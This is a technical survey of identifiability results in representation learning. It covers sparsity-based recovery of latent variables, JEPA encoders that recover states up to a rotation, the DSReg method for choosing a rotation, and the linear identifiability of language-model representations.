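### Sparse effects of actions

Changing labels leave a linear ambiguity when the latent variables' random disturbances have a fixed variance, as is common in models of motion. Lachapelle and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by assuming mechanism sparsity, meaning that each action or past latent variable affects only a few present ones. Their 2021 theorem also assumes an exponential family. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and describes what a learner recovers when the sparsity pattern is not informative enough to separate all the latent variables.

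Both papers assume that the present latent variables are independent of one another given the past states and actions. Take the log density of the present state and differentiate it once with respect to a latent variable and once with respect to an action. The results form a matrix H with one row per latent variable and one column per action, and an entry can be nonzero only if that action affects that latent variable. For two observationally equivalent models,

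Ĥ = Tᵀ·H.

This has the same form as J_f̂ = J_f·T, transposed, with actions in place of observed variables. The sparsity proof therefore also applies here, under a span condition on the columns of H. Among models that fit equally well, the learner picks one with the fewest action-to-latent edges. Then zᵢ can depend on ẑⱼ only if every action that affects zᵢ also affects zⱼ. This is the containment rule, with the set of actions that affect a latent variable in place of its footprint.

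One assumption is much easier to defend for latent states over time, because T depends on the present state alone. One can hold that state fixed and vary the past states and actions, which changes H but not T. For a single snapshot, T could vary along with the Jacobian, and only the requirement on T* excluded models that copy the observations. Lachapelle and colleagues state their span condition with the present state fixed and the past states and actions varying, so they need no counterpart to that requirement.

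In the photograph, the lamp's footprint contains the ball's, so the footprint conditions fail. The lamp's brightness can still be identified if someone records when they turn a dimmer that affects only the lamp. Because the dimmer does not affect the ball, the brightness can't depend on the learned counterpart of the ball's position, so one learned variable is an invertible function of the brightness. The other may still mix position with brightness, since no recorded action affects the ball.

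An action can also stand for an experiment with unknown targets. Suppose that one experiment changes z₁ and z₂, another changes z₁ and z₃, and a third changes z₂ and z₃. All three latent variables are identifiable, even though every experiment changes two of them, because the set of experiments that change one variable never lies inside the set for another. The span condition limits such designs. If an action shifts the means of two latent variables in a fixed proportion, its column of H always points in the same direction and can't span a plane. In an example from the 2024 paper, an action a shifts one mean by a and another by a². The column is proportional to (1, 2a), and its values at different a span the plane.

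### Sparse effects of the past

The same idea works without actions if past latent variables affect present ones sparsely. Call zⱼ a parent of zᵢ, and zᵢ a child of zⱼ, if past values of zⱼ affect the present value of zᵢ. The matrix of second derivatives now has T on both sides, Ĥ = Tᵀ·H·T, which restricts both parents and children. As a result, zᵢ can depend on ẑⱼ only if zⱼ has all the parents and all the children of zᵢ. When the learner uses actions as well, zⱼ must also respond to every action that affects zᵢ. Recovery is component-wise if no two latent variables meet these requirements, which is a restatement of the graphical criterion of Lachapelle and colleagues.

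Their running example is a scene with a tree, a robot and a ball. The tree stays where it is, the robot can bump into the tree, and the ball can bounce off either.

| | Parents | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | tree | tree, robot, ball |
| Robot | tree, robot | robot, ball |
| Ball | tree, robot, ball | ball |

The tree's only parent is also a parent of the robot, but one of the tree's children is not a child of the robot, so the tree's position can't depend on the learned variable for the robot. Similar mismatches rule out such dependence for the other pairs, so all three positions are identifiable. If the robot starts to follow the ball, the ball becomes a parent of the robot. The ball and the robot then have the same parents and children, so their learned variables may mix, while the tree's remains separate.

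More generally, the criterion holds whenever each latent variable affects its own future and no two latent variables affect each other. The first condition makes zᵢ its own parent and child. If zⱼ had all the parents and children of zᵢ, then zᵢ would be both a parent and a child of zⱼ, which the second condition rules out.

Counting edges can still select the wrong model if the transitions are linear. Suppose that the next value of each of two latent variables is 0.5 times its own value plus 0.3 times the other's, plus independent Gaussian noise of equal variance. Their sum and difference evolve separately, multiplied at each step by 0.8 and 0.2 respectively, plus noise. The true model has four edges and the model rotated by 45 degrees has two, so the rotated one has the lower sparsity penalty. The matrix H is constant here, so the span condition fails. This is a small case of an example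 in the 2024 paper. That example also includes an action that affects only z₁, which adds one edge to the true model and two to the rotated one. Counting only action edges therefore excludes the rotation, but counting all edges selects it, because the rotated model has four in total and the true model has five.

The 2024 theorem about past states also has a restrictive span condition. The proof sets the past latent value equal to the present one so that the same T appears on both sides of H. If the next state depends only on the current one, by an unchanging rule and without actions, this leaves nothing to vary, and the condition fails whenever there are two or more edges. Lachapelle and colleagues cover such processes by assuming an exponential family. For example, with Gaussian disturbances of fixed variance, T is the same everywhere, so the proof doesn't need to hold the state fixed.

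In the 2021 experiments, a random network mapped ten latent variables to twenty observed ones. Lachapelle and colleagues trained variational autoencoders with a learned on-off mask for each possible edge and a penalty on the number of edges. With a suitable penalty, the model's MCC was well above that of the existing methods. Without the penalty, the same model scored about as well as the existing methods, so the gain can be attributed to the penalty. Most of the existing methods had a high R² and a low MCC, as expected when only a linear ambiguity remains. The penalty still helped, but less, on data sets that violated an assumption, except on temporal data with too little variation in the transitions.

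### Reading causal edges from learned dynamics

The assumption that latent variables in the same frame do not affect one another is reasonable if the camera takes frames quickly. If it takes one frame per second, the robot can reach the ball and push it between two frames, and the ball's position then depends on the robot's position in the same frame. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (Yamada, Morioka and Kawahara, 2026) allows such effects. Each latent variable is a function fᵢ of its parents in the same frame, its parents in the previous frame and its own noise εᵢ. The same-frame edges form no cycles. An observed label changes the noise distributions but not the functions fᵢ or the observation map.

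Two present latent variables are "linked" if they remain dependent given the label, the past state and all other present latent variables. The theorems assume the following.

1. A smooth invertible map, the same at all times and under all labels, relates the learned state to the true one, and the transition densities are positive and smooth.
2. A rank condition like the earlier one holds, with rank 2n plus the number of linked pairs.
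3. If zⱼ is linked to zᵢ and to everything else that zᵢ is linked to, then some past or future latent variable is linked to zᵢ but not to zⱼ. The derivatives that connect successive states must also not cancel.
4. The learned model has no more links than the true one, both within a frame and between frames.
5. The noise distributions belong to exponential families with k of at least 2, and vary enough with the label.
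6. Each fᵢ is continuously differentiable.

The first four conditions give component-wise identifiability, and adding the last two also identifies the causal edges. The second condition requires a higher rank than before because each pair of linked variables now appears together in a term of the log density, which adds an unknown to the equations. Two variables with a common effect count as linked even if neither affects the other. If z₁ and z₂ both affect z₃ in the same frame, there are three linked pairs and the required rank is 9. The nine vectors can come from different past states as well as different labels, so nine labels are not necessary.

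The edges come from a Jacobian support, but not that of the map from one state to the next. If the robot's past position affects its present position, which in turn affects the ball, that map makes the ball depend on both positions, although only the present one affects it directly. Yamada and colleagues instead learn the inverse transition, which computes the noise from the present and past states. Differentiating zᵢ = fᵢ with the noise as the unknown gives

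∂εᵢ/∂zⱼ = −(∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ)/(∂fᵢ/∂εᵢ)

for every possible parent zⱼ, present or past. The left side is nonzero somewhere exactly when zⱼ is a direct parent of zᵢ.

For example, let the robot's position be r and the ball's b, with past values r′ and b′, and suppose that b = b′ + tanh(r − b′) + ε. Then ε = b − b′ − tanh(r − b′), so the Jacobian row for ε includes b's two true parents, r and b′, and omits r′, which affects b only through r.

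If the push depended only on the robot's present position, so that ε = b − b′ − tanh(r), the theorem might not apply. The second condition can't hold if there are same-frame edges and every noise variable is a function of the present state plus a function of the past state. At a fixed present state, all the derivatives in the condition then depend on only 2n numbers, two per noise variable, so their rank can't exceed 2n. The condition therefore fails for all linear transitions with same-frame edges and for many simple nonlinear ones.

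Yamada and colleagues tested the method on five latent variables with nonlinear transitions and Gaussian noise that differed across 256 environments. The table gives averages over ten seeds. An F1 score of 1 means that the learned edges match the true ones exactly.

| Method | MCC | F1, same-frame edges | F1, edges from the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their method, classifying environments | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
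| Their method, matching states with labels | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| IDOL | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| LEAP | 0.37 | not applicable | 0.38 |

IDOL does not use the labels, and LEAP uses them but allows no same-frame effects, so the data did not suit either. The second version of the new method recovered fewer same-frame edges partly because it needed more data. The true edges are unknown for the recordings of people walking and the weather data, and Yamada and colleagues measured only how well the learned states supported forecasts. Their method had the lowest error at all four reported horizons for walking and in five of eight weather regions. The theory of the noise variables assumes that there are as many observed variables as latent ones, which is far from true for video.

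### Which latent variables a task needs

A robot that opens a drawer needs the positions of the drawer and its own gripper, but can ignore the lighting. Separating the relevant latent variables, as a group, from the rest is enough for such purposes. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation*, by Zheng and colleagues, treats tasks as observed variables that depend on the latent state through the actions taken.

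If q maps the latent state to the task variables, and q̂ is the corresponding map in an observationally equivalent model, then J_q̂ = J_q·T. Row k of the support of J_q indicates which latent variables are relevant to task k. Both theoretical results assume the span condition, including its requirement on T*.

- Proposition 2: for every task, the learned model has at least as many relevant latent variables as the true one.
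- Theorem 2: if the learned support also has no more entries in total than the true support, the learned variables relevant to task k are an invertible function of the true variables relevant to task k, and of nothing else.

The proposition follows from the first two steps of the sparsity proof, which match each relevant latent variable to a different relevant learned one. It does not guarantee that the learned variables are free of irrelevant information. For the theorem, the sparsity limit makes the two supports equal, and the containment rule applies with tasks in place of observations. A relevant latent variable can't depend on the learned counterpart of an irrelevant one, because only the relevant one affects task k. With the relevant variables listed first, T therefore has the form

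| | Learned relevant | Learned irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| True relevant | A | 0 |
| True irrelevant | B | C |

T is invertible, so A is too, and the inverse of T has a zero block in the same place. The learned relevant group therefore depends only on the true relevant group.

The published proof also includes the claim that B is zero. This claim rests on the same faulty independence argument as in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, and the cubic example refutes it here too if we treat the example's two observations as tasks. The theorem still holds because it does not require B to be zero. But adjusting the learned relevant variables may still change irrelevant parts of the scene.

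Within the group, the variables can mix arbitrarily. If a car's braking depends on the distance to an obstacle and on speed, each learned variable may combine the two. More tasks can reduce this mixing. If steering depends on distance and lane position, distance is the only latent variable that affects both tasks, so the containment rule isolates it. The learned variable for speed may still contain distance, but not lane position.

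The requirement on T* is again the weak point, and it is harder to meet with tasks because there are usually fewer tasks than latent variables. Suppose the braking task is the deceleration needed to stop in time, v²/(2d), where v is speed and d is distance. A model can use this quantity as one latent variable and d as another. The task then depends on one learned variable instead of two, so the sparsity penalty is lower than for a model that learns v and d, and only the requirement on T* excludes this solution. A specialist model trained this way might keep the needed deceleration and discard speed and distance, which would be enough for braking but not for a new task.

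In simulations where a fifth of the latent variables were relevant, Zheng and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder with an L1 penalty on the map from states to tasks. R² was high for the relevant part and low for the irrelevant part. The model evidently kept most of the relevant information, so the collapse in the braking example did not occur in these simulations.

The video experiment tests an earlier step, finding out which tasks are active at which times. Each task is a common effect of actions at several moments, so those moments become dependent once the outcome is known. If a drawer ended up open after two pulls and the first was weak, the second must have been strong. According to the theorem, a task involves two segments of a sequence exactly when their states remain dependent given the task and the neighbouring states. On sports videos with several overlapping interactions,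 the method reached a mean average precision of 0.25 out of 1, against 0.09 to 0.12 for the alternatives, which is a clear improvement but still far from reliable labelling.

Zheng and colleagues also trained an image generator on pictures of cats, using attributes such as "wearing a hat" as tasks. With the sparsity penalty, editing the relevant latent variables changed mainly the intended attribute, whereas without it colours changed too. They judged these results by eye. Edits this selective would require B to be close to zero, which the theorem does not guarantee.

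## Encoders trained by prediction: recovery up to a rotation, then a choice of rotation

Most of the methods so far train a model to reproduce its observations. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead trains only an encoder, which turns each observation into a vector called its representation, so that the representations of related observations, such as successive frames of a video, can be predicted from one another. The encoder can then leave out details that matter only for reconstructing the observation. Giving every observation the same vector would make prediction trivial, so a JEPA needs a further constraint. LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, pushes the representations towards a standard Gaussian distribution, whose coordinates are independent.

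Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved that this method can recover the latent state up to a rotation. They assume that the state z consists of d independent standard Gaussian variables, and that the next state is

z⁺ = ρz + √(1−ρ²)·η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive values of each latent variable. Let ẑ and ẑ⁺ be the representations of two successive observations. The alignment loss is the average of ‖ẑ⁺ − ẑ‖². If the representations are exactly standard Gaussian, this loss is at least 2(1−ρ)d, and an encoder reaches the minimum only if ẑ = Qz for some orthogonal matrix Q, which is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

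### Why nonlinear features cost more

A coordinate of the representation with mean 0 and variance 1 contributes 2 − 2r to the loss, where r is the correlation between its successive values. For a linear feature such as z₁, r is ρ. For the quadratic feature (z₁² − 1)/√2, r is ρ², which is lower. This is because, given z₁, the next value z₁⁺ has mean ρz₁ and variance 1 − ρ², so the mean of (z₁⁺)² − 1 is ρ²(z₁² − 1). The table gives the contributions to the loss for ρ = 0.9.

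| Feature | Correlation between successive values | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| (z₁² − 1)/√2 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| z₁z₂ | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| (z₁³ − 3z₁)/√6 | 0.729 | 0.542 |

These features are products of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under a Gaussian distribution. Any feature with finite variance is a weighted sum of such products. A product of total degree k has correlation ρᵏ with its own next value and none with the next value of any other product. A feature's correlation with its own next value is therefore a weighted average of ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on, and it equals ρ only if the feature is linear. For example, a feature with a tenth of its variance in quadratic terms has a loss of 0.218 instead of 0.2. Since the d linear features must also be uncorrelated and have variance 1, they form a rotation of z.

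The proof imposes no condition on the Jacobian of the observation map. The map only has to preserve the latent state, so that some encoder can reach the minimum of the training loss. All the other assumptions are about the latent process.

A second theorem covers encoders that only come close to the minimum. If the loss is δ above the minimum for a linear encoder of the same variance, and the covariance matrix of the representation differs from the identity by at most ε, then some rotation Q satisfies

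average of ‖ẑ − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², with D = δ/(2ρ(1−ρ)).

For ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0, the bound is 0.11, summed over all coordinates. For ρ = 0.99, the same δ gives a bound of about 1.7, because linear and quadratic features then have nearly the same prediction error.

### Equal rates of change

All latent variables must also have the same ρ. Suppose ρ is 0.95 for the ball's position and 0.85 for the lamp's brightness. The square of the position then has a correlation of 0.95², or about 0.90, so it adds less to the prediction loss than the brightness does. If an encoder's two coordinates only have to be uncorrelated and have variance 1, the encoder will represent the position and its square and ignore the lamp. Klindt and colleagues observed this substitution in their experiments.

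If the rates differ by less, so that every linear feature still adds less to the prediction loss than any quadratic one, the encoder recovers the state up to a rotation, and the differences between the rates determine which rotation. The covariance matrix between ẑ⁺ and ẑ is Q·diag(ρ₁, …, ρ_d)·Qᵀ, and when the ρ values are all different, its eigenvectors are the columns of Q up to order and sign. When the rates are equal, this matrix is ρ times the identity and contains no information about Q.

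The form of the transition also matters. In a counterexample that Klindt and colleagues credit to Siddharth Ancha, a latent variable changes sign before each step if its magnitude is below 1. It is then multiplied by ρ and noise is added, as usual. The distribution remains Gaussian, but with ρ = 0.9 the correlation between successive values is only 0.54. The sign change does not affect the square, whose correlation remains 0.81, so the quadratic feature is now more predictable than the linear one. This cannot happen when the variable evolves in continuous time through small random steps with constant noise, because a Gaussian distribution then requires a linear transition.

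### Latent variables that are not Gaussian

Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse for independent, stationary latent variables whose next value is a function of the current one plus independent noise. If every encoder that minimises the loss with uncorrelated, unit-variance outputs is linear, the latent variables must be Gaussian.

The proof works in continuous time. An optimal encoder learns the features that change most slowly. For a latent variable with density p and noise strength K, such a feature φ satisfies

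(1/p)·(K·p·φ′)′ = −λφ

for some constant λ. If φ(z) = z, this reduces to K·(log p)′ = −λz. The log-density is then quadratic, which makes p Gaussian.

The departure from linearity can be small. If a latent variable moves at random between walls at −1 and 1, its distribution is uniform and its slowest feature is sin(πz/2), which has a correlation of 0.993 with z. Klindt and colleagues also sketch the case where all latent variables follow the same non-Gaussian process. The encoder should then recover a rotation of φ(z₁), …, φ(z_d), where φ is an increasing function. These transformed variables are independent and non-Gaussian, so linear ICA could undo the rotation. In the Gaussian case, the encoder can recover the latent variables exactly up to a rotation, but ICA cannot find the axes.

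*Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) identifies other distributions that allow exact linear recovery. One is the uniform distribution on a sphere, which could describe the direction from which a camera views an object. The encoder must then produce representations spread uniformly over a sphere instead of Gaussian ones. This does not contradict the converse, because the coordinates of a point on a sphere are not independent, and adding independent noise to them would move the point off the sphere. In general, the coordinates must span all the slowest features, so no nonlinear feature can be equally slow.

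On an ordinary sphere, a quadratic feature has correlation ρ³, compared with ρ² in the Gaussian case. For ρ = 0.9, this is 0.729 instead of 0.81. Nonlinear features therefore lower the correlation more on the sphere, which makes the guarantee for imperfect training tighter. This advantage shrinks as the dimension grows.

Nicollier and colleagues tested three kinds of latent state with images of a robot whose position was drawn from a Gaussian, an object seen from a random direction, and an arm with two joint angles, which together form a torus. The table gives the R² for predicting the latent state linearly from the representation.

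| Latent state | Gaussian target | Sphere target | Torus target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position (Gaussian) | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.606 |
| Viewing direction (sphere) | 0.669 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Two joint angles (torus) | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.996 |

The matching target was best in every row, but the 0.996 is an average over the five of ten runs that trained successfully. The other five averaged 0.597. Choosing the right target also requires knowing the geometry of the latent state in advance.

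### Tests of linear recovery

In simulations with Gaussian latent variables and an invertible network as the observation map, Klindt and colleagues obtained an R² above 0.999 for up to 2,048 latent variables. At 4,096, R² fell to 0.66, but raising the batch size from 256 to 1,024 restored it to 0.9994. In one two-dimensional test, the observation map twisted the latent plane into a spiral without changing its Gaussian distribution. The observations therefore already met the Gaussian constraint, and only the alignment loss could undo the twist.

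LeJEPA did worse on realistic motion. It reached an R² of 0.95 on images of a two-joint robot arm when the joint angles were Gaussian and ρ was 0.99. When the images came from recordings of an arm carrying out a task, linear functions of the joint angles explained at most about half the variance of the representation. These recordings violated several assumptions at once, since the angles were not Gaussian, changed at different rates and were restricted by joint limits.

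### What a rotation leaves undecided

The rotation does no harm for some purposes. Klindt and colleagues proved that a planner chooses the same actions in the learned coordinates as in the true ones if the quantity it minimizes, such as the distance to a goal state, does not change under rotation. But someone who wants to move the ball without changing the light needs to know which direction in the representation corresponds to the ball.

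No test on the representations alone can find that direction when the latent variables are Gaussian and share one ρ. The pair (Qz, Qz⁺) has the same joint distribution as (z, z⁺), so every statistic is the same for both pairs.

*SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of observations that share some latent variables and differ in others. Suppose the two photographs in each pair show the ball in the same place under different lighting. The method reserves one part of the representation for the ball and requires it to be equal within each pair. Because the representation is already a rotation of the true state, this part is A₁z_ball + A₂z_light for fixed matrices A₁ and A₂. Equality within a pair means that A₂ times the change in the lighting variables is zero. If the changes over all pairs span every direction in which the lighting can vary, A₂ must be zero. Since Q is orthogonal,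 the rest of the representation then contains no information about the ball.

This gives block identifiability. If the lamp's colour always changed in proportion to its brightness, some mixture of the two would stay constant within every pair, and the encoder could place that mixture in the ball's part. Hua and colleagues show that when equality holds only approximately, the leakage is at most √(ε/μ), where ε is the mean squared difference within pairs and μ measures the variation in the direction that varies least.

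### Choosing the sparsest rotation

*DSReg*, whose name is short for dependency-sparsity regularisation, needs no such pairs. It uses the way observations depend on the learned variables, which a rotation does change. Write D(z) for the Jacobian of the observation map. If we apply a further rotation R to the representation, the new variables are z̃ = Rẑ = RQz, so z = QᵀRᵀz̃ and

∂x/∂z̃ = D(z)·Qᵀ·Rᵀ.

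Here the identity J_f̂ = J_f·T holds with T = QᵀRᵀ, an orthogonal matrix that is the same at every latent value. The method selects a rotation R that gives J_f̂ the fewest nonzero entries. If no two latent variables have the same footprint, and no fixed weights cancel the derivatives of any observation, then RQ is a signed permutation, so the method recovers every latent variable up to order and sign.

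For two latent variables, mixing adds a nonzero entry to the Jacobian for each observation that only one of them affects. The proof extends this to any number of variables. If effects don't cancel, a learned variable affects every observation that is affected by any true variable it changes. Since T is invertible, we can assign each learned variable a different true variable among those it changes, as in the earlier sparsity proof. Each learned variable affects at least the observations that its assigned true variable affects, so no rotation has fewer nonzero entries than the true model.

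A tie would require each learned variable's footprint to equal that of its assigned true variable. Among the true variables that take part in mixing, let v be one whose footprint contains no smaller footprint. The learned variable assigned to v is mixed, so it also changes a second true variable. In a tie, the second variable's footprint must lie inside v's, so the two must be equal, which contradicts the assumption that all footprints differ. The argument requires T to be orthogonal because orthogonality excludes the one-way mixing that nested footprints otherwise allow.

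### The search in practice

In practice, neither D nor Q is known, so the algorithm estimates their product from data.

1. Train LeJEPA, rescale its representations so that their covariance is the identity, and freeze the encoder.
2. Pick a set of anchor points, and find the k nearest neighbours of each one in representation space.
3. At each anchor a, regress the differences in the observations on the differences in the representations. A small penalty on the coefficients (ridge regression) keeps the estimate stable. The resulting matrix Bₐ approximates ∂x/∂ẑ near the anchor.
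4. Search for the rotation R that minimises the average of ‖Bₐ·Rᵀ‖₁ over the anchors.

The regressions are local linear predictors of the observations, so the method uses the observations but trains no decoder. A rotation changes neither the alignment loss nor the Gaussian distribution, so the search can start from an encoder that is already trained. The number of neighbours k must exceed the number of latent variables d, and *DSReg* recommends 1.5d. In a synthetic test in which each observation depended on two latent variables, MCC was 0.85 with 128 latent variables and 0.82 with 2,048, where a random rotation would score about 0.09.

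Restricting the search to rotations prevents the L1 norm from falling just because a variable's scale has changed, but minimizing the norm can still select a slightly wrong rotation. In the cubic example, x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = z₁ + z₂ + z₂³, with independent standard Gaussian latent variables, the average L1 norm of the Jacobian is 6 in the true coordinates but about 5.86 after a rotation of 6 degrees. Minimizing an exact count of nonzero entries would still select the true coordinates. *DSReg* reports the same problem with the L1 norm in some of its random test cases. Using a count of the entries above 0.05 instead recovered the latent variables at least as well but took about twice as much computation. Using that count only to refine the L1 solution took seconds.

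### How much error the guarantee allows

A robustness theorem covers errors in the estimated Jacobian. Suppose that each row is off by at most ε at almost every latent value, and count only entries that exceed a threshold τ somewhere, with τ greater than ε. The guarantee depends on two constants. The first is σ, which measures how far the derivatives are from cancelling. The second, which we can call κ(δ), describes rotations at a distance of at least δ from every signed permutation. Each of these adds at least one entry to the Jacobian, and κ(δ) is the least weight with which the extra entry can appear. If the derivatives are bounded and

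τ + ε < σ·κ(δ),

every rotation that minimises the count lies within δ of a signed permutation.

For x₁ = z₁ + sin z₂ and x₂ = z₂ + sin z₂, σ is about 0.37 and κ(0.4) is about 0.28, so τ + ε must be below about 0.105. Since τ exceeds ε, the error in each row can be at most about 0.05, while the derivatives are around 1. A distance of 0.4 corresponds to a rotation of about 16 degrees, so even this accuracy guarantees only rough recovery. In simulations, the method succeeded in every case the theorem covers and in many others, with both the count and the L1 norm. The theorem covers only the count, and there is no guarantee that the errors of the nearest-neighbour regressions stay below ε everywhere.

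### Nested and identical footprints

In one set of experiments, *DSReg* replaces the encoder with a random rotation of the true state and gives the algorithm the exact Jacobian. With 8 to 128 latent variables, the algorithm recovered the variables almost perfectly when no footprint lay inside another, when one global variable's footprint contained all the others, and when two footprints differed in a single observation. That last case needed more anchors, because only one row of the Jacobian distinguishes the two variables. When two footprints were identical, the algorithm could not separate the two variables, but it recovered the plane they span with a correlation of at least 0.998.

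Another test varied how nonlinear the observations were. With purely linear observations, the no-cancellation condition fails and the algorithm returned a mixture. MCC passed 0.9 when the nonlinear part made up about a tenth of each observation and levelled off near its maximum at about a third.

The algorithm also worked on encoders trained from scratch. In that test, z₁ affected every observation, z₂ affected all but the first, and so on, so the footprints were nested in a chain. MCC was close to 1 for every number of latent variables tried.

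### Encoders trained from pixels

The image tests compare the same trained encoder before and after the rotation. In the first data set, each of eight factors sets the brightness of its own part of the image. In the second, each factor moves one coloured object along its own lane. The third is Shapes3D, with six factors. The last column gives √R², where R² measures how well a linear function of the whole representation predicts the latent variables. When the latent variables have equal variance, MCC can't exceed this value, because no single learned variable can predict a latent variable better than all the learned variables together.

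| Images | MCC before | MCC after | Highest possible MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of eight parts | 0.625 | 0.958 | 0.958 |
| Eight moving objects | 0.591 | 0.961 | 0.961 |
| Shapes3D | 0.640 | 0.921 | 0.928 |

On the first two data sets, the algorithm also matched an oracle that used the true latent values to choose the best rotation, so almost all of the remaining error comes from the encoder. These two data sets are easy because each factor has its own region of the picture. Shapes3D is a better test because the footprint of the object's size lies inside the footprint of its colour.

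Methods that use only the representation did not help. On synthetic data with an exact rotation, principal component analysis, FastICA and Varimax (a classical rotation method from factor analysis) had MCCs of 0.62 to 0.64, compared with 0.65 for no correction and 0.90 for DSReg. DSReg's shortfall from 1 is due to the L1 norm, since the encoder and the Jacobians were exact.

The hardest images came from dSprites, a data set of white figures on a black background that vary in shape, size, orientation and position. The encoder recovered the latent state only partly, with an R² of about 0.53, so MCC could not exceed 0.73. DSReg reached about 0.60, which was better than two variational autoencoders with tuned penalties. *DSReg* attributes the low score to the encoder alone. The footprints may also have lowered it, because the figure can appear in most parts of the picture and all five factors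 therefore affect nearly the same pixels.

### Control and editing

To test whether separate latent variables are useful, *DSReg* restricts each task to a few learned variables. For control, a linear model learns from 64 recorded steps how actions change the state, using at most two inputs to predict each variable. A planner uses the model to rank action sequences, and the simulator runs the best one. The table gives the average error before and after the rotation.

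| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Moving between two rooms | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Pushing a block | 1.45 | 1.10 |
| Sliding a puck with a robot arm | 1.24 | 0.85 |

In the editing test, the goal image differs from the starting image mainly in one factor. The program changes the learned variable that differs most between the two images and retrieves the nearest real image at each step. An edit succeeds if the intended factor reaches its goal while the others stay close to their starting values. The rotation improved editing, control, prediction and the detection of physically implausible steps.

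These tasks used an exact rotation of the true state. With encoders trained from pixels, the gains were smaller. The control error fell from 0.63 to 0.52, and the R² of five-step predictions rose from 0.74 to 0.81. The gains also depend on restricting the task to a few variables; the rotation made no difference when a task could use the whole representation. This is expected, since a linear model can undo a rotation given enough data.

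All of these results come from simulated or rendered data, and most of the encoders were trained on data generated from Gaussian latent variables with the same ρ. Some training sets had rare factor values or correlated pairs of factors, and the rotation still helped. The puck-sliding task used recordings of a simulated robot arm, but it started from the true state. No test trained an encoder on recordings of a working robot, the kind of data on which LeJEPA's linear recovery failed. On such data, DSReg would start from a representation that is not a rotation of the true state, and choosing another rotation could not fix that.

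## What language-model training fixes about internal representations

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. The training objective doesn't include latent variables, yet researchers often find variables such as the language of a text in the numbers the network computes. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* distinguishes statistical identifiability, which means that networks with the same predictions contain the same variables, from structural identifiability, which means that those variables match something in the process that produced the text. The first does not imply the second, because every network trained on the photographs of the ball and the lamp could learn the same mixture of position and brightness.

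### From equal predictions to a linear map

In its last step, a language model turns the text x into a vector r(x) of m numbers, its final-layer representation. Each token y also has a learned vector w(y), and the product r(x)·w(y) is the token's logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(r(x)·w(y)) / Σ exp(r(x)·w(y′)), summed over all tokens y′.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that this form almost determines r(x). The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare a token y with a reference token y₀:

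log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = r(x)·(w(y) − w(y₀)).

If a second model, with r̂ and ŵ, gives the same probabilities, its differences of logits must be the same too. Now choose m tokens besides y₀, and let the differences w(y) − w(y₀) be the columns of a matrix W, with Ŵ defined likewise. Then Wᵀr(x) = Ŵᵀr̂(x) for every text. If both matrices are invertible,

r(x) = A·r̂(x), with A = (Wᵀ)⁻¹Ŵᵀ.

The same invertible matrix A relates the two representations for every text, a property called linear identifiability. The proof uses no derivatives and requires no assumption about how the text was generated.

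The rank condition, called diversity in these papers, requires m linearly independent differences of token vectors, and therefore at least m + 1 tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, far more than the dimension of its representation. Only one model needs to meet the condition if its representations also span all m dimensions, because A could not produce them all without being invertible. The theorem also covers BERT and ordinary image classifiers, which end in the same softmax step.

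Suppose there are only three tokens, and two models have the following two-dimensional vectors.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| w("maybe") | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| w("yes") | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| w("no") | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| r(x) for a text with probabilities 4/7 for "yes", 2/7 for "no" and 1/7 for "maybe" | (1.39, 0.69) | (0.69, 0.69) |

The first model's coordinates are the log-odds of "yes" against "maybe" and of "no" against "maybe". The second model's coordinates are the log-odds of "yes" against "no" and of "no" against "maybe". Here A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Both models contain the same information but divide it differently between their coordinates.

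### Properties that all equivalent models share

If the rank condition fails, the predictions do not constrain part of the representation. Suppose the token vectors were (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0). The second coordinate of r(x) would never affect a prediction, so it could be any function of the text.

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) characterise what the predictions still determine. They project the representations and the token vectors onto the subspaces that affect differences of logits. Two models make the same predictions exactly when compatible linear maps, invertible between these subspaces, relate one model's projections to the other's. The models can have representations of different sizes, but the subspaces must have the same dimension, which the paper calls effective complexity. This dimension equals the rank of a table of log-odds against y₀, with one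 row per text and one column per token, so it depends only on the predictions.

The unused part of the representation can matter if a system feeds its representation back into itself instead of choosing a token, as some reasoning methods do. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that such a loop may not work properly even if token predictions are accurate, because the representation can drift in directions that don't affect any token's probability.

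Marconato and colleagues then ask which linear properties all equivalent models share. One is linear probing, which means reading a variable from a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates. Suppose we append the question "Is the text written in English?" to a text s. A probe with weights a and constant b succeeds if a·r(s) + b equals the model's log-odds of answering "yes" rather than "no". These log-odds are predictions, so they are the same in an equivalent model. Since a·r(s) = (Aᵀa)·r̂(s), a probe with weights Aᵀa succeeds in that model. The probe therefore exists in all equivalent models or in none, as long as it relies only on the part of the representation that affects predictions.

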